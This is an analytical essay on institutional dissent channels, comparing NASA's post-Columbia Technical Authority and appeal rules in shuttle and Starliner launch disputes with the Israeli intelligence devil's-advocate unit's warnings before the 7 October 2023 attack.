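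NASA's *NPR 7120.5D*, the 2007 edition of its rules for managing space flight programs, established three lines of Technical Authority, for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* say these lines carry out recommendation R7.5-1 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) but cover every space flight program, whereas CAIB had asked for an authority over the shuttle alone. According to the FAQs, different organizations can waive different requirements because whoever set a requirement best understands why it exists.

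| What CAIB recommended | Technical Authority under the 2007 rules |
|---|---|
| Set the technical standards | Kept for standards set by headquarters or a center. Programs set additional requirements of their own |
| Alone grant waivers | Kept for those same standards. Programs can waive their own additional requirements |
| Own hazard reporting and conduct integrated analysis | Weakened: engineers paid by the program do the detailed analysis, with guidance from their center |
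| Analyze trends and decide what is an anomaly | Not among the duties that the rules name |
| Independently verify launch readiness | Kept: the chief engineer and the heads of safety and medicine certify it to the administrator |
| Approve recertification of the shuttle | Largely irrelevant once the government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 |
| Receive funding directly from headquarters | Kept in part: funding must come from outside the program |
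| Have no responsibility for cost or schedule | Mostly kept, with an exception for some chief engineers |

The Technical Authority kept substantial control over waivers. For example, a project that builds a pressure tank with a larger safety margin than NASA requires can later give up the extra margin on its own, but it needs outside approval to go below NASA's minimum. If the Technical Authority refuses, the project must accept the refusal, withdraw the request or appeal.

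The exception in the last row applied to chief engineers who also managed systems engineering for the program they were supposed to check. The program manager had a say in appointing them. NASA recognized that this dual role conflicted with its principle that nobody should grade his own work, and it barred these engineers from waiving agency or center requirements.

Losing the power to decide what counts as an anomaly matters more. In October 2002, managers declined to class a foam loss as an anomaly. A Technical Authority with a seat on their board could have objected, but the program's chair would still have decided. Ordinary engineers also still depended on program money, which CAIB had identified as a source of influence in the safety offices. The department heads above them had independent funding but got much of their information from people without it.

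Griffin's version had advantages, since an isolated expert can lose touch with current work and a department can carry on after one person leaves. But CAIB had wanted an organization that could investigate a danger on its own initiative, and the 2007 arrangement worked best when a program asked it for permission.

### From disagreement to appeal

The 2007 rules also told employees what to do when they disagreed. A team first had to discuss the issue openly, with all the available facts, and without suppressing anyone's view or retaliating. If it couldn't agree, it was supposed to quickly take the matter to a level of management that could settle it. Anyone who still disagreed with the decision could appeal to the next level up.

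When a written record is appropriate, the two sides prepare a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their differing positions and reasons, the likely effects, and each side's recommendations. A representative of each side approves the statement. It then goes to the program's managers and the relevant Technical Authority, with notice to the management level above those who will decide. In an emergency, the sides can present their cases orally to all the affected organizations and write them down afterwards.

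Management must document its decision and send it to the dissenter and to the managers who received notice. The decision becomes part of the program's record. A dissenter who is unhappy with the decision or how management reached it can appeal again, up to the administrator.

This addresses several of the failures over Columbia. If an engineer had filed a formal dissent, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, could not have cancelled a request for pictures without telling the engineers why. She would have had to write down her belief that nothing could be done, in a document that others could dispute. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a set of training slides, cites the decision to refuse those pictures as one reason for having a Technical Authority. But the appeal process would have been more useful, because taking no pictures did not require a waiver.

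Someone still has to start the process. When a board votes, the FAQs give a member three choices: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a formal "Dissenting Opinion". To raise one, the member must believe that the decision should change for the good of NASA, consider the issue important enough for higher management, and specifically ask for a formal review. Somebody who disagrees but "can live with it" does not qualify. This threshold keeps minor disagreements from reaching headquarters, but it may also exclude engineers who have serious doubts they can't yet support, as several of those who worried about Columbia did.

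A formal dissent doesn't automatically stop work. Program managers may proceed "at risk" while others consider the appeal, provided they inform the level above them. This is reasonable for design decisions, which engineers can often reverse, but an appeal still pending at liftoff can no longer stop the launch. Under the rules, managers should resolve the dissent first "whenever possible". Senior managers who receive notice can intervene, but their intervention isn't automatic.

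### STS-121: two refusals and a launch

The first major dispute came in June 2006, before NASA had issued the 2007 rules. Discovery was due to fly again on 1 July, on mission STS-121. NASA had removed the wind deflectors from the tank because one had shed foam the previous July. Concerns remained about the "ice-frost ramps", more than 30 smaller pieces of foam over the brackets that held fuel-pressurization lines and a cable tray.

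The largest known piece to come off an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the foam that struck Columbia. But *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that computer models allowed for pieces of up to 0.2 pounds. A piece that size could destroy the orbiter if it broke off at the worst moment from the worst place. Engineers could not prove that larger pieces were impossible, according to Spaceflight Now. When they tested a new design in a wind tunnel, a large chunk blew off, while the old design shed only a little foam. Hale, by then the shuttle program manager, preferred to fly with the old ramps. He argued in *NASA's Next Shuttle to Fly Without Ice Frost Ramp Fix* for making one change at a time, since removing the deflectors was already the largest aerodynamic change in the shuttle's history.

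NASA classified the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", which made Discovery's flight the first shuttle flight with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category. The meaning of "probable" is unclear. In *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, Harwood (2006) explained it as the chance of a catastrophe over the program's remaining 17 flights, but five days later he put the period at about 100 flights. If "probable" means even odds, the risk per flight would be about 4% over 17 flights or 0.7% over 100. Engineers also disagreed about whether the ramps belonged in the category at all.

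Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, had opposed sending the tank to Florida with the old ramps. At the flight readiness review, which ended on 17 June, they voted against launching. A group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centers also called the risk unacceptable, according to *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). O'Connor and Scolese signed the flight certificate but crossed out the statement that they concurred, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he would not appeal.

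They gave two reasons for stopping there. Mainly, they thought the foam threatened the orbiter and not the crew. If the heat shield was damaged beyond repair, the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis or Russian Soyuz capsules. The second reason was that an appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had attended the review, heard their arguments and formally accepted the risk. O'Connor said he had voted no to make sure the decision went to Griffin's level. He believed the risk was too great for the shuttle program to accept by itself, but that the administrator could accept it for the agency.

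Griffin's case for flying also depended on the difference between losing a shuttle and losing a crew. He disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" classification, but said the launch involved a "programmatic risk". The government intended to retire the shuttle in 2010, and NASA needed the remaining flights to finish the space station. Waiting would leave too little time for them. He added that after another major incident he would not want to continue the shuttle program.

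The crew's safety depended on more than reaching the station, and the rescue was the weak point. Atlantis would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor acknowledged that there would be no time to redesign them. NASA would have had to launch a second crew with the same kind of foam that had just disabled the first shuttle. A second failure was less likely because engineers had looked for signs that removing the deflectors would make the ramps more dangerous and found none.

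Schedule pressure, which CAIB had warned about, clearly influenced Griffin's decision. Managers in 2003 had mostly not discussed its influence, but Griffin explained it publicly and accepted responsibility for the result. Others could therefore challenge his reasons, as they had not been able to challenge Ham's.

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing does not prove Griffin right, because even with a 4% risk, a safe flight was 96% likely.

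### STS-119: a broken valve and three reviews

On 14 November 2008, as Endeavour climbed toward orbit, flight controllers noticed an unexpected increase in hydrogen flow from one of its engines. One of the three valves that kept the right pressure in the shuttle's hydrogen tank had malfunctioned. An X-ray on 19 December showed a problem with the valve's poppet, a tapered plug that moves inside it, and inspectors found that a fragment had broken off. Such a fragment could puncture a hydrogen line and cause a catastrophe. This kind of break had never happened in flight, although two valves had failed similarly in tests in the early 1990s.

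*Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes what happened next. It appeared in NASA's own magazine and presents the episode as a success, but press reports from the time confirm the main events. Discovery was due to fly next, on STS-119, and managers wanted to launch it before mid-March to avoid interfering with a Soyuz flight to the space station. They could not simply fit new valves, because only twelve certified ones existed and nobody had made any for years. Inspecting the old ones was also difficult. Small cracks were visible under a microscope only after polishing, which invalidated a valve's certification, and NASA had shut down the facility that could retest the valves.

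At the first readiness review, on 3 February 2009, engineers said they did not understand the flow around the valve well enough to estimate the chance of another break. NASA delayed the launch while several centers fired fragments at samples of the lines and modelled how a fragment would travel. Meanwhile, Spaceflight Now reported that small cracks in the valves now appeared to be common. Some managers wanted to redesign the valves before flying, while others thought the tests had already shown Discovery to be safe (Harwood, 2009, *NASA officials poised for shuttle launch date debate*).

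The second review, on 20 February, lasted more than 13 hours. Over a hundred people attended, and new results arrived during the meeting. One chart of safety margins still had entries marked "to be determined". Gene Grush, an engineer, then learned in a call from Stennis Space Center that its impact tests had used the wrong material, and he stood up and told the others. The test particles were softer than a real fragment, so the results were too optimistic.

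Bill Gerstenmaier, who headed space operations and chaired the review, did not rush the discussion. Toward the end he described the problems a delay would cause for the space station and the shuttle schedule. Some people heard this as pressure to approve the launch, and others as information they needed. He gave the groups forty minutes to confer and then polled them. The engineering and safety organizations and some of the center directors said they were not ready. Gerstenmaier set no launch date. "We were not driven by schedule pressure," he said afterwards, according to SpaceNews.

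Columbia's managers had expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but in February 2009 NASA stopped the launch because engineers could not show that the valves were safe.

The delay also allowed a second look at eddy-current inspection, which uses electromagnetic fields to find cracks. Engineers had initially dismissed it because the probe was too big for the valve. Charles Bryson of Marshall Space Flight Center tried it anyway and got promising results. His colleague Rene Ortega told the team working on the problem and helped arrange for Bryson to examine more poppets. Bryson then worked with a group from Johnson that had better equipment to develop a reliable way to find flaws without polishing. Other work suggested that small cracks grew slowly, so engineers could choose valves whose flaws were unlikely to cause a failure within one flight.

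The third review approved the launch on 6 March. Discovery lifted off on 15 March, after a delay for an unrelated hydrogen leak, and completed its mission safely.

STS-119 is good evidence that NASA's engineers had become more willing to say no, but it was a fairly easy test of a minority's influence. The objectors included whole organizations and several center directors. Waiting also did little harm, since two more weeks of work produced an answer and Discovery still flew by mid-March. Nobody knows whether managers would have been as patient if the problem had taken six months to solve.

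### The two launches against the five tests

| Test | STS-121, 2006 | STS-119, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote it down | Yes, by hand on the flight certificate | Yes, at least in the technical presentations |
| It reached the person who decides | Yes: Griffin attended the review | Yes: Gerstenmaier chaired the review |
| It got a reasoned answer | Yes, in the review and in public | Yes: Gerstenmaier agreed that the work was incomplete |
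| It could change an action | Yes: Griffin could have delayed, but chose to fly | Yes: NASA postponed the launch |
| Someone reopened it when new evidence came | Yes: engineers kept refining the risk models up to the review | Yes: the new inspection method led to a third review |

Both warnings continued to get attention, including the one that Griffin rejected. It is less clear how much the formal procedures helped. Neither dispute needed a joint written statement or a series of appeals, because the objectors were already in the room with the person who would decide. O'Connor and Scolese held two of the most senior technical posts in the agency, so their example doesn't show that an engineer several levels down would now send the kind of e-mail that Rodney Rocha was afraid to send in 2003.

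Both disputes also concerned a shuttle on the ground, where NASA could always delay the launch. Once a damaged spacecraft is in orbit with a crew, waiting is also dangerous, and managers have to choose between two risky ways to bring the crew home. NASA had to apply its procedure to that choice in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule was docked at the space station.

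## The Israeli unit's four warnings before 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, a Sabbath and a Jewish holiday, Hamas attacked southern Israel from the Gaza Strip under cover of thousands of rockets. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, the army later counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the border fence. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. AMAN had judged that the enemy did not want a war, as it had before the surprise attack of 1973, fifty years and a day earlier. Unlike in 1973, it had a devil's-advocate unit, the Revision Department, whose head says he disputed that judgment four times in the weeks before the attack.

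### The officer's account

These warnings became public through Israel's Channel 12 television, which quoted a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays the report and gives his sequence of events:

- On 21 September he sent out a note setting out his case.
- On 26 September he sent a second note and spoke at AMAN's annual strategic assessment session.
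- On 27 September he made the same argument at a weekly debate before AMAN's director, Major General Aharon Haliva.

He wrote that the notes went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". AMAN believed Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet, but he argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw its strategic position changing. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

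All of this rests on his own word. He wrote eight weeks after the attack, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a reason to show that they had seen it coming. The Times of Israel quotes no reply from the army. Neither note seems to be public, and no recipient seems to have confirmed or denied reading one. But he gave dates and occasions that colleagues could easily have contradicted, including a debate in front of AMAN's director. He probably did make the argument when he says he did, but it is much less certain who read it.

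The nearest thing to a denial came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, before the letter. In late October 2023 he wrote on social media that "under no circumstances and at no stage" had anyone warned him of Hamas's war intentions, Israel National News reports. He deleted the post the next morning, but according to The Jerusalem Post he repeated that evening that senior security officials had given him no warning. Both men could be telling the truth, since a note addressed to the political leadership may get no further than an aide, and a forecast of a "confrontation" is not necessarily a forecast of war.

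These four warnings are easy to confuse with four warning letters that AMAN itself passed on between March and July 2023, as the army's spokesman has confirmed. Those letters were about how Israel's enemies viewed the damage that year's internal conflict had done to the country's cohesion. Brigadier General Amit Sa'ar, who headed AMAN's research, had also written a letter to the prime minister and the security cabinet, to be sent after the holiday. It said that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas believed they had an opportunity to attack, according to Israel National News. AMAN's leaders were therefore worried about war in general but calm about Gaza.

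Other Israeli assessments were more reassuring than the unit's notes. Israel National News, citing Channel 12, reported that the Mossad issued a paper about two weeks before the attack saying that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not seek a military confrontation. The army had also set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings*, these teams delivered their conclusions at the end of September and largely agreed with AMAN that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want an escalation.

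Israel had rival estimators and appointed critics, so a minister who followed the discussion in late September 2023 could reasonably have concluded that AMAN's theory had been challenged and had held up, though one small office still objected.

### Jericho Wall and Sergeant V.

Israel had known the outline of the attack since 2018, when its intelligence services uncovered a version of Hamas's invasion plan. Ynet reports that Netanyahu heard of it that year. In May 2022 AMAN obtained a more detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall". The plan was to overrun the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, and attack Israeli towns and bases. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack involved several dozen attackers and six to eight crossing points, far fewer than in Hamas's plan.

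Most senior officers who discussed the document thought it described a force Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it was about to launch. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it only twice in 2022. That November, a summary of a Southern Command conference devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid" rather than an invasion.

Some of those officers thought the plan was new. According to Felesteen, a Palestinian newspaper relaying a July 2026 report by Israel's public broadcaster Kan, the army showed the 2022 version to the head of Southern Command, AMAN's director and the head of operations, among others, without telling them about the earlier versions. Knowing that Hamas had kept revising the plan for four years would have made it much harder to dismiss as a fantasy.

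Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff from January 2023, did not hear of the plan until after the attack, though he had previously headed AMAN and Southern Command. Shlomi Binder, then head of the Operations Division and now AMAN's director, also received no briefing on it, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*.

Two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers in AMAN insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. The best known is V., a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an e-mail that she sent in late September or early October 2023 to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior intelligence officers. She wrote that Hamas's training showed it already had forces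 who had practiced the attack, and that "it is no longer a plan only on paper". She borrowed Ezekiel's image of the lookout who sees the sword coming and must warn the people.

A lieutenant colonel had answered her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the division's intelligence officer firmly rejected the possibility that Hamas would carry out the plan. He has filed objections to the army's decision to blame him personally, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026).

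The head of the Revision Department and V. challenged different parts of the same estimate. Hanauer and Connell describe two assumptions behind it: that Hamas was content to govern Gaza and did not want to disturb the calm, and that it lacked the ability to launch a large attack. The department gave reasons why Hamas would soon want a fight, but the published extracts do not describe what form the fight would take. V. had evidence of what Hamas could do, but little to say about why it would act that autumn. Skeptics could therefore answer V. that Hamas had no motive, and answer the department that Hamas was capable only of another round of rockets. A paper that combined the two arguments would have addressed both objections.

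### Whether the unit knew

Nothing public shows that the Revision Department had seen Jericho Wall or heard of V.'s warnings, and the published parts of its head's letter mention neither. Business Insider's *New report says the IDF's elite intelligence unit saw signs* (2023) recounts Israeli media reports, published before he wrote the letter, that a member of Unit 8200 had described Hamas's drills in detail in July. He was explaining how he had tried to warn his superiors, so if he had also pointed to the drills, he would have had good reason to say so. Channel 12 may have cut such a passage, or he may have omitted it for secrecy, but the simpler explanation is that he did not have the evidence.

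The unit was entitled to see nearly raw intelligence. According to Idan Roll, a former deputy foreign minister writing in The Jerusalem Post, it probably saw little of it in practice, because the volume of material forced its officers to rely mainly on finished research summaries. If so, they were reading the work of the analysts whose assumptions they had to challenge, who had already set the plan aside. Roll is arguing for a new oversight body and does not say how he knows what the officers read. The plan may also have reached the unit, since the Gaza Division's intelligence staff circulated a detailed analysis of it, with maps, in May 2022.

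The Revision Department and the people with the minority warning seem never to have worked together, even though they were in the same directorate. V. wrote to the officers responsible for Gaza, as the chain of command would suggest. There is no report that she copied in the Revision Department or wrote one of AMAN's "different opinion" memos, or that the department looked for people like her. Shlomo Kashi had found the evidence of Hezbollah's anti-ship missile by starting from a specific question. The answer to a similar question, "How would Hamas attack if it wanted to?", was on file.

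### Why the warnings changed nothing

The unit's sympathizers tend to blame a lack of staff. Pascovich writes that it had two officers at its founding. Roll calls its decline partly "quantitative", though he describes a unit that stayed small while Unit 8200 and other collectors expanded. Both descriptions can be right, because an office that stays the same size in a growing directorate has more to read every year. A bigger staff might well have found Jericho Wall, but it would not have made anyone answer the notes the unit did write.

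The content of the notes is a better explanation. The words "soon" and "a confrontation" gave commanders no date or method of attack. Senior officers saw Hamas's roughly 15,000 rockets as the main threat from Gaza, so even a general who fully believed the notes would probably have thought of air defenses before infantry. The warning could still have justified a small precaution, such as a few more companies on the border over the holiday, but the published argument did not suggest one, so somebody else had to think of it. In this respect the unit did worse than Major Y., who in 2006 had told his colleagues to look for a building.

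The unit's reasoning may not have been quite right either. Hamas had been preparing the attack long before the Saudi talks of 2023. According to DW, the army's inquiry found that Hamas considered carrying out the plan as early as May 2021, and Ynet reports that Hamas came close at least twice in the two years before the attack. The progress of the talks may have affected the timing. But anyone who thought the talks were Hamas's only reason to fight would have relaxed if the talks had collapsed, and Hamas might have attacked anyway.

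It is plausible, though nearly impossible to check, that readers who had seen many of the unit's papers treated the notes of 21 and 26 September as routine. It isn't clear whether the notes counted as formal contrary papers, which Amos Yadlin's rule of 2008 obliged the research division to answer, or whether anyone still followed the rule fifteen years later. Readers should have recognized from two notes and two talks within a week that this officer was not just doing his job, but to do so they would have needed to know how rarely he repeated himself.

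Rank matters a great deal in V.'s case. Hanauer and Connell conclude that AMAN's hierarchical culture led officers to stifle dissent, especially from women working as analysts and border lookouts, many of whom had also reported Hamas's preparations. Rank matters less for the unit's head, who had access to the director and used it. Roll argues that an officer whose promotion depends on the people he criticizes will hold back. That may be true over a career, but the unit's head gave four warnings before the attack.

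Stein (2024) argues in *Bringing Politics Back In* that accounts based on psychology and organization overlook political leaders, whose worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge what they hear. According to Jonathan Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, the belief that Hamas would not start a war came to a considerable extent from the politicians themselves. They had built a policy on that belief, in which Hamas would keep Gaza in order and its rule there gave the government a reason not to negotiate with any Palestinian leadership over land and statehood. A warning that Hamas was about to start a fight therefore challenged this policy as well as the forecast.

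This probably explains much of the silence from the political side, and it fits how little effect AMAN's own four letters seem to have had. It cannot explain why the chief of staff had never heard of Jericho Wall. Jonathan Roll similarly holds the politicians at least as responsible as the intelligence services, without excusing the services' mistakes. The evidence so far suggests that politics made the warnings unwelcome, but that they were also easier to ignore because information about the motive and the method reached people separately, if at all.

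On the night before the attack, Hamas operatives activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards inside Gaza, Ilnai (2024) reports in *Revealed*. An officer woke Halevi and told him that intelligence officials unanimously believed Hamas was in routine mode. According to Israel Hayom (2026), Halevi sat in his study, wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a page, and tried to imagine what Hamas was plotting. He was acting as his own devil's advocate, and doing it well, but he did not know that AMAN had a document containing the answer. At about 4 a.m. he held a call with the heads of Southern Command and the Operations Directorate, without anyone from AMAN, and asked for only measured steps to avoid exposing Israel's sources.

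| Test | The unit's head | V. |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote it down | Yes, twice, by his account | Yes |
| It reached the person who decides | Probably: AMAN's director heard it, but nobody has confirmed that ministers read it | No: the chief of staff did not even know of the plan |
| It got a reasoned answer | None known | No: a senior officer called it imaginary |
| It could change an action | Only weakly: it named no method, place or date | Yes: commanders could have asked for more troops |
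| Someone reopened it when new evidence came | No sign of it on the night of 6 October | No sign of it on the night of 6 October |

### Inquiries and reforms since the attack

The army's first inquiries, published in February 2025, found a "broad failure in intelligence gathering and research" (Jewish Insider, *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy*, 2025). Information that contradicted the accepted view had been available until the last hours before the attack, but AMAN's officers did not use it to test their assumptions. The following month, the Shin Bet reported that it too had known of Hamas's battle plan since 2018 and had not considered it a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025).

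A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. Its November 2025 report listed the lack of engagement with Jericho Wall among the causes of the disaster, according to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The report also said that army units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" beforehand, as quoted in TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. This makes it harder to blame a shortage of information, though collection on Gaza was also poor. In *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures"), Uri Bar-Joseph thinks that the 1973 surprise was mainly a failure of assessment, while 2023 was also a severe failure of collection, and that the mechanisms for control and doubt inside intelligence research failed both times.

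Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, Halevi's successor, responded by appointing another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate the handling of Jericho Wall. Numa's panel could settle whether the Revision Department ever saw the plan. In July 2026 Numa said publicly that the army had failed to understand Hamas's plans for about a decade although they lay in front of it. But on 5 October 2026, ten months after his appointment, his findings were still unpublished. Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general who had led one of the army's inquiry teams, complained about the delay in an interview reported by the Israeli news site Srugim. He suspects that the army is holding the findings back because of the coming election. He also believes that some of them concern Zamir, who once headed Southern Command. Solomon offered no document for either claim, but it is awkward that Zamir appointed a panel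 that may have to judge his own record.

Numa can examine only military officials. Ben-Zur (2026), in *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7*, asks whether the prime minister properly exercised his authority over intelligence, a question none of the army's inquiries can answer. The government has refused to set up a state commission like the one Agranat led, with members appointed by the Supreme Court. In May 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset panel revises bill creating political probe into Oct. 7*, a parliamentary committee was advancing a bill for a commission appointed by politicians, which the opposition had promised to boycott. So there may be no official finding on who in the political leadership received the notes of September 2023.

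On 4 October 2026 Zamir gathered the army's senior officers to close the October 7 investigations. He presented V., by then a chief warrant officer, with a certificate of appreciation and told the audience that the army must not allow "intellectual tyranny", according to Fabian's *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7*. The gesture was generous and may encourage another sergeant to give a warning. But an organization can honor a dissenter whom events have proved right without treating people any better while their warnings are still in doubt.

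Three changes could help a minority warning more directly. The army has made issuing warnings AMAN's core mission. Ofer Guterman, David Siman-Tov and Ehud Eran argue in a study of Israel's security doctrine that warning had stopped being AMAN's organizing idea in the decades before the attack. The army also says that it will base readiness on what enemies can do instead of what they seem to intend, and that it will update its reference scenarios every six months. Under those rules, V.'s evidence would have counted even with officers who were sure that Hamas wanted quiet, and someone would have had to review the plan regularly. Cost is still a difficulty, as it was in 1973, because Israel cannot prepare for everything its enemies are able to do.

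As far as outsiders can tell, less has changed for the devil's advocate unit. Idan Roll says AMAN's director decided to strengthen it after the attack, but gives no figures. The reform AMAN publicized in July 2026 mostly concerned the battlefield and included doubling the number of intelligence officers in each battalion. AMAN officials also spoke of humility and of listening to junior soldiers who challenge prevailing assumptions, according to Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence*. In a letter quoted in Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*, intelligence reservists complained that the army had set up "no structured system" for hearing dissent, and called for a critical oversight body. In *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm"), even Yosef Kuperwasser, who wrote approvingly of AMAN's tools for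 dissent in 2007, now calls for rethinking its control processes and the makeup of its research teams.

Idan Roll proposes putting the oversight body outside the defense establishment. A law would guarantee that it exists and can see every agency's raw data, and it would report to the prime minister, the defense minister, the security cabinet and a parliamentary committee. Unrestricted access is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it would have let a skeptic find Jericho Wall without waiting for an analyst to mention it. But the agencies isolated earlier outsiders, and staff could have the legal right to search a database without knowing which sergeant to call. Fabian's list of lessons from the October conference does not include a duty to answer a contrary paper.

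## NASA's dissent channels in the Starliner and Artemis II decisions, 2024 to 2026

In the summer of 2024 NASA again had to settle a dispute over whether a spacecraft was safe while its crew was in orbit, and this time the cautious engineers prevailed. On 24 August it decided to land Boeing's Starliner capsule empty and leave its two astronauts on the International Space Station until a SpaceX capsule could bring them home. Eighteen months later NASA published an investigation in which people who attended the meetings described yelling, lobbying and distrust. By then a retired astronaut was publicly criticizing the heat shield on Artemis II, the first flight in more than 50 years to send people toward the Moon. Nearly 300 current and former NASA employees had also signed a protest submitted as a formal dissent.

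### Launching Starliner with a known weakness

NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to build capsules that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It wanted two different vehicles so that a fault in one would not leave it without transport. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried a crew in 2020, but Boeing fell years behind.

Starliner's weak point was its small thrusters, which keep the capsule pointing the right way while larger engines slow it for the descent. Tests before the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. Thrusters failed on that flight and on the second, in 2022. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the heat problem, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), a detailed account of the later investigation. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in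 December 2025, said that the inquiries into the two uncrewed flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause.

Starliner also had a design flaw. NASA required the propulsion system to survive any two failures during the deorbit burn, which brings the capsule out of orbit, and Starliner's could not. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). The Spokesman-Review reported that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress, could not tell how NASA had decided to exempt some of the thrusters from a failure-tolerance rule, since neither flights nor qualification tests supported such a waiver. The Technical Authority had kept more control over waivers after 2007 than over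 anything else. If the panel could not follow the reasoning behind this one, the authority had either approved it on a poor record or played too small a part in the decision.

No formal dissent against the launch has become public, possibly because of exhaustion. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA's staff, Isaacman (2026) wrote that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The investigators calculated that in the five years before the flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Witnesses also routinely said they believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

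### Eleven weeks of argument

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a planned stay of about eight days at the space station. The capsule already had one small helium leak, and eventually seven of the eight helium manifolds in its service module leaked. As it approached the station, its computer shut down five underperforming thrusters, and Starliner could no longer move forward. Controllers got four of them working again, and it docked. The investigators later endorsed the docking because backing away could have made the thruster problem worse.

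The helium leaks were manageable. Closing the manifolds stopped them, and NASA estimated that Starliner had ten times as much helium as it needed for the trip home. The thrusters were harder to understand. In July, engineers at White Sands in New Mexico reproduced the loss of thrust on the ground and found that a Teflon seal had swollen in the heat and restricted the flow of propellant. They still could not predict how much firing the thrusters would tolerate on the way home. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, told reporters that he was concerned about a combination of thruster failures and helium leaks during the deorbit burn, according to SpaceNews.

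Boeing maintained that its tests had already shown the capsule was safe for the crew. In early August, key NASA engineers on the program's control board could not agree that it was, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Cowing's *Boeing And NASA Simply Cannot Get Their Act Together On Starliner* (2024). Stich later said that "the teams were very split" (Inverse, *Inside Tension Between NASA, Boeing Over Starliner's Return*, 2024).

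The disagreement moved up through the ordinary reviews. NASA's three Technical Authorities had staff on the Starliner teams. Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, was to chair a flight readiness review, whose decision could then go to Administrator Bill Nelson. In SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*, safety chief Russ DeLoach contrasted this process with the shuttle era, when program managers had "near unilateral" power to decide, but he admitted that hearing everyone out was slow.

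Rumors circulated that engineers had filed formal dissents. NASA officials replied in mid-August that they had not reached a consensus, so there was nothing to dissent from, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). They were right about the procedure, which lets people appeal a decision. But for more than two months there was no decision to appeal, while many employees believed their only real task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. People can work for weeks under an unstated presumption like that without anyone having to defend it in writing.

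At the review on 24 August, every NASA representative supported returning the capsule without its crew, and Boeing said it would support either choice. NASA (2024) attributed the decision to "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence". The agency thus treated disagreement among experts as a reason to keep the crew off the capsule, whereas Columbia's engineers had been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

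The dissenters in 2024 could also offer a much easier alternative. NASA took two astronauts off the next Crew Dragon flight to free seats for Wilmore and Williams, who returned in March 2025 after about nine months. The change was expensive and disruptive, but it spared the pair a descent in Starliner that nobody could say was safe. Linda Ham had assumed during Columbia's flight that she had no such option. It is hard to know whether Starliner's doubters would have won if the only other choice had been a hurried rescue.

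Starliner landed on target at White Sands on 7 September. One of the 12 thrusters on the crew capsule failed on the way down, but a backup took over, and officials said none of the problems would have prevented a safe return with a crew. But the investigators later wrote that if the one remaining thruster for that direction had also failed, it "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

### How the dissenters were treated

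KQ2 reports that NASA initially let the Commercial Crew Program investigate its own Starliner mission. NASA says it chartered an independent team in February 2025 and that the team finished in November. NASA released the 312-page report on 19 February 2026, with many technical details blacked out.

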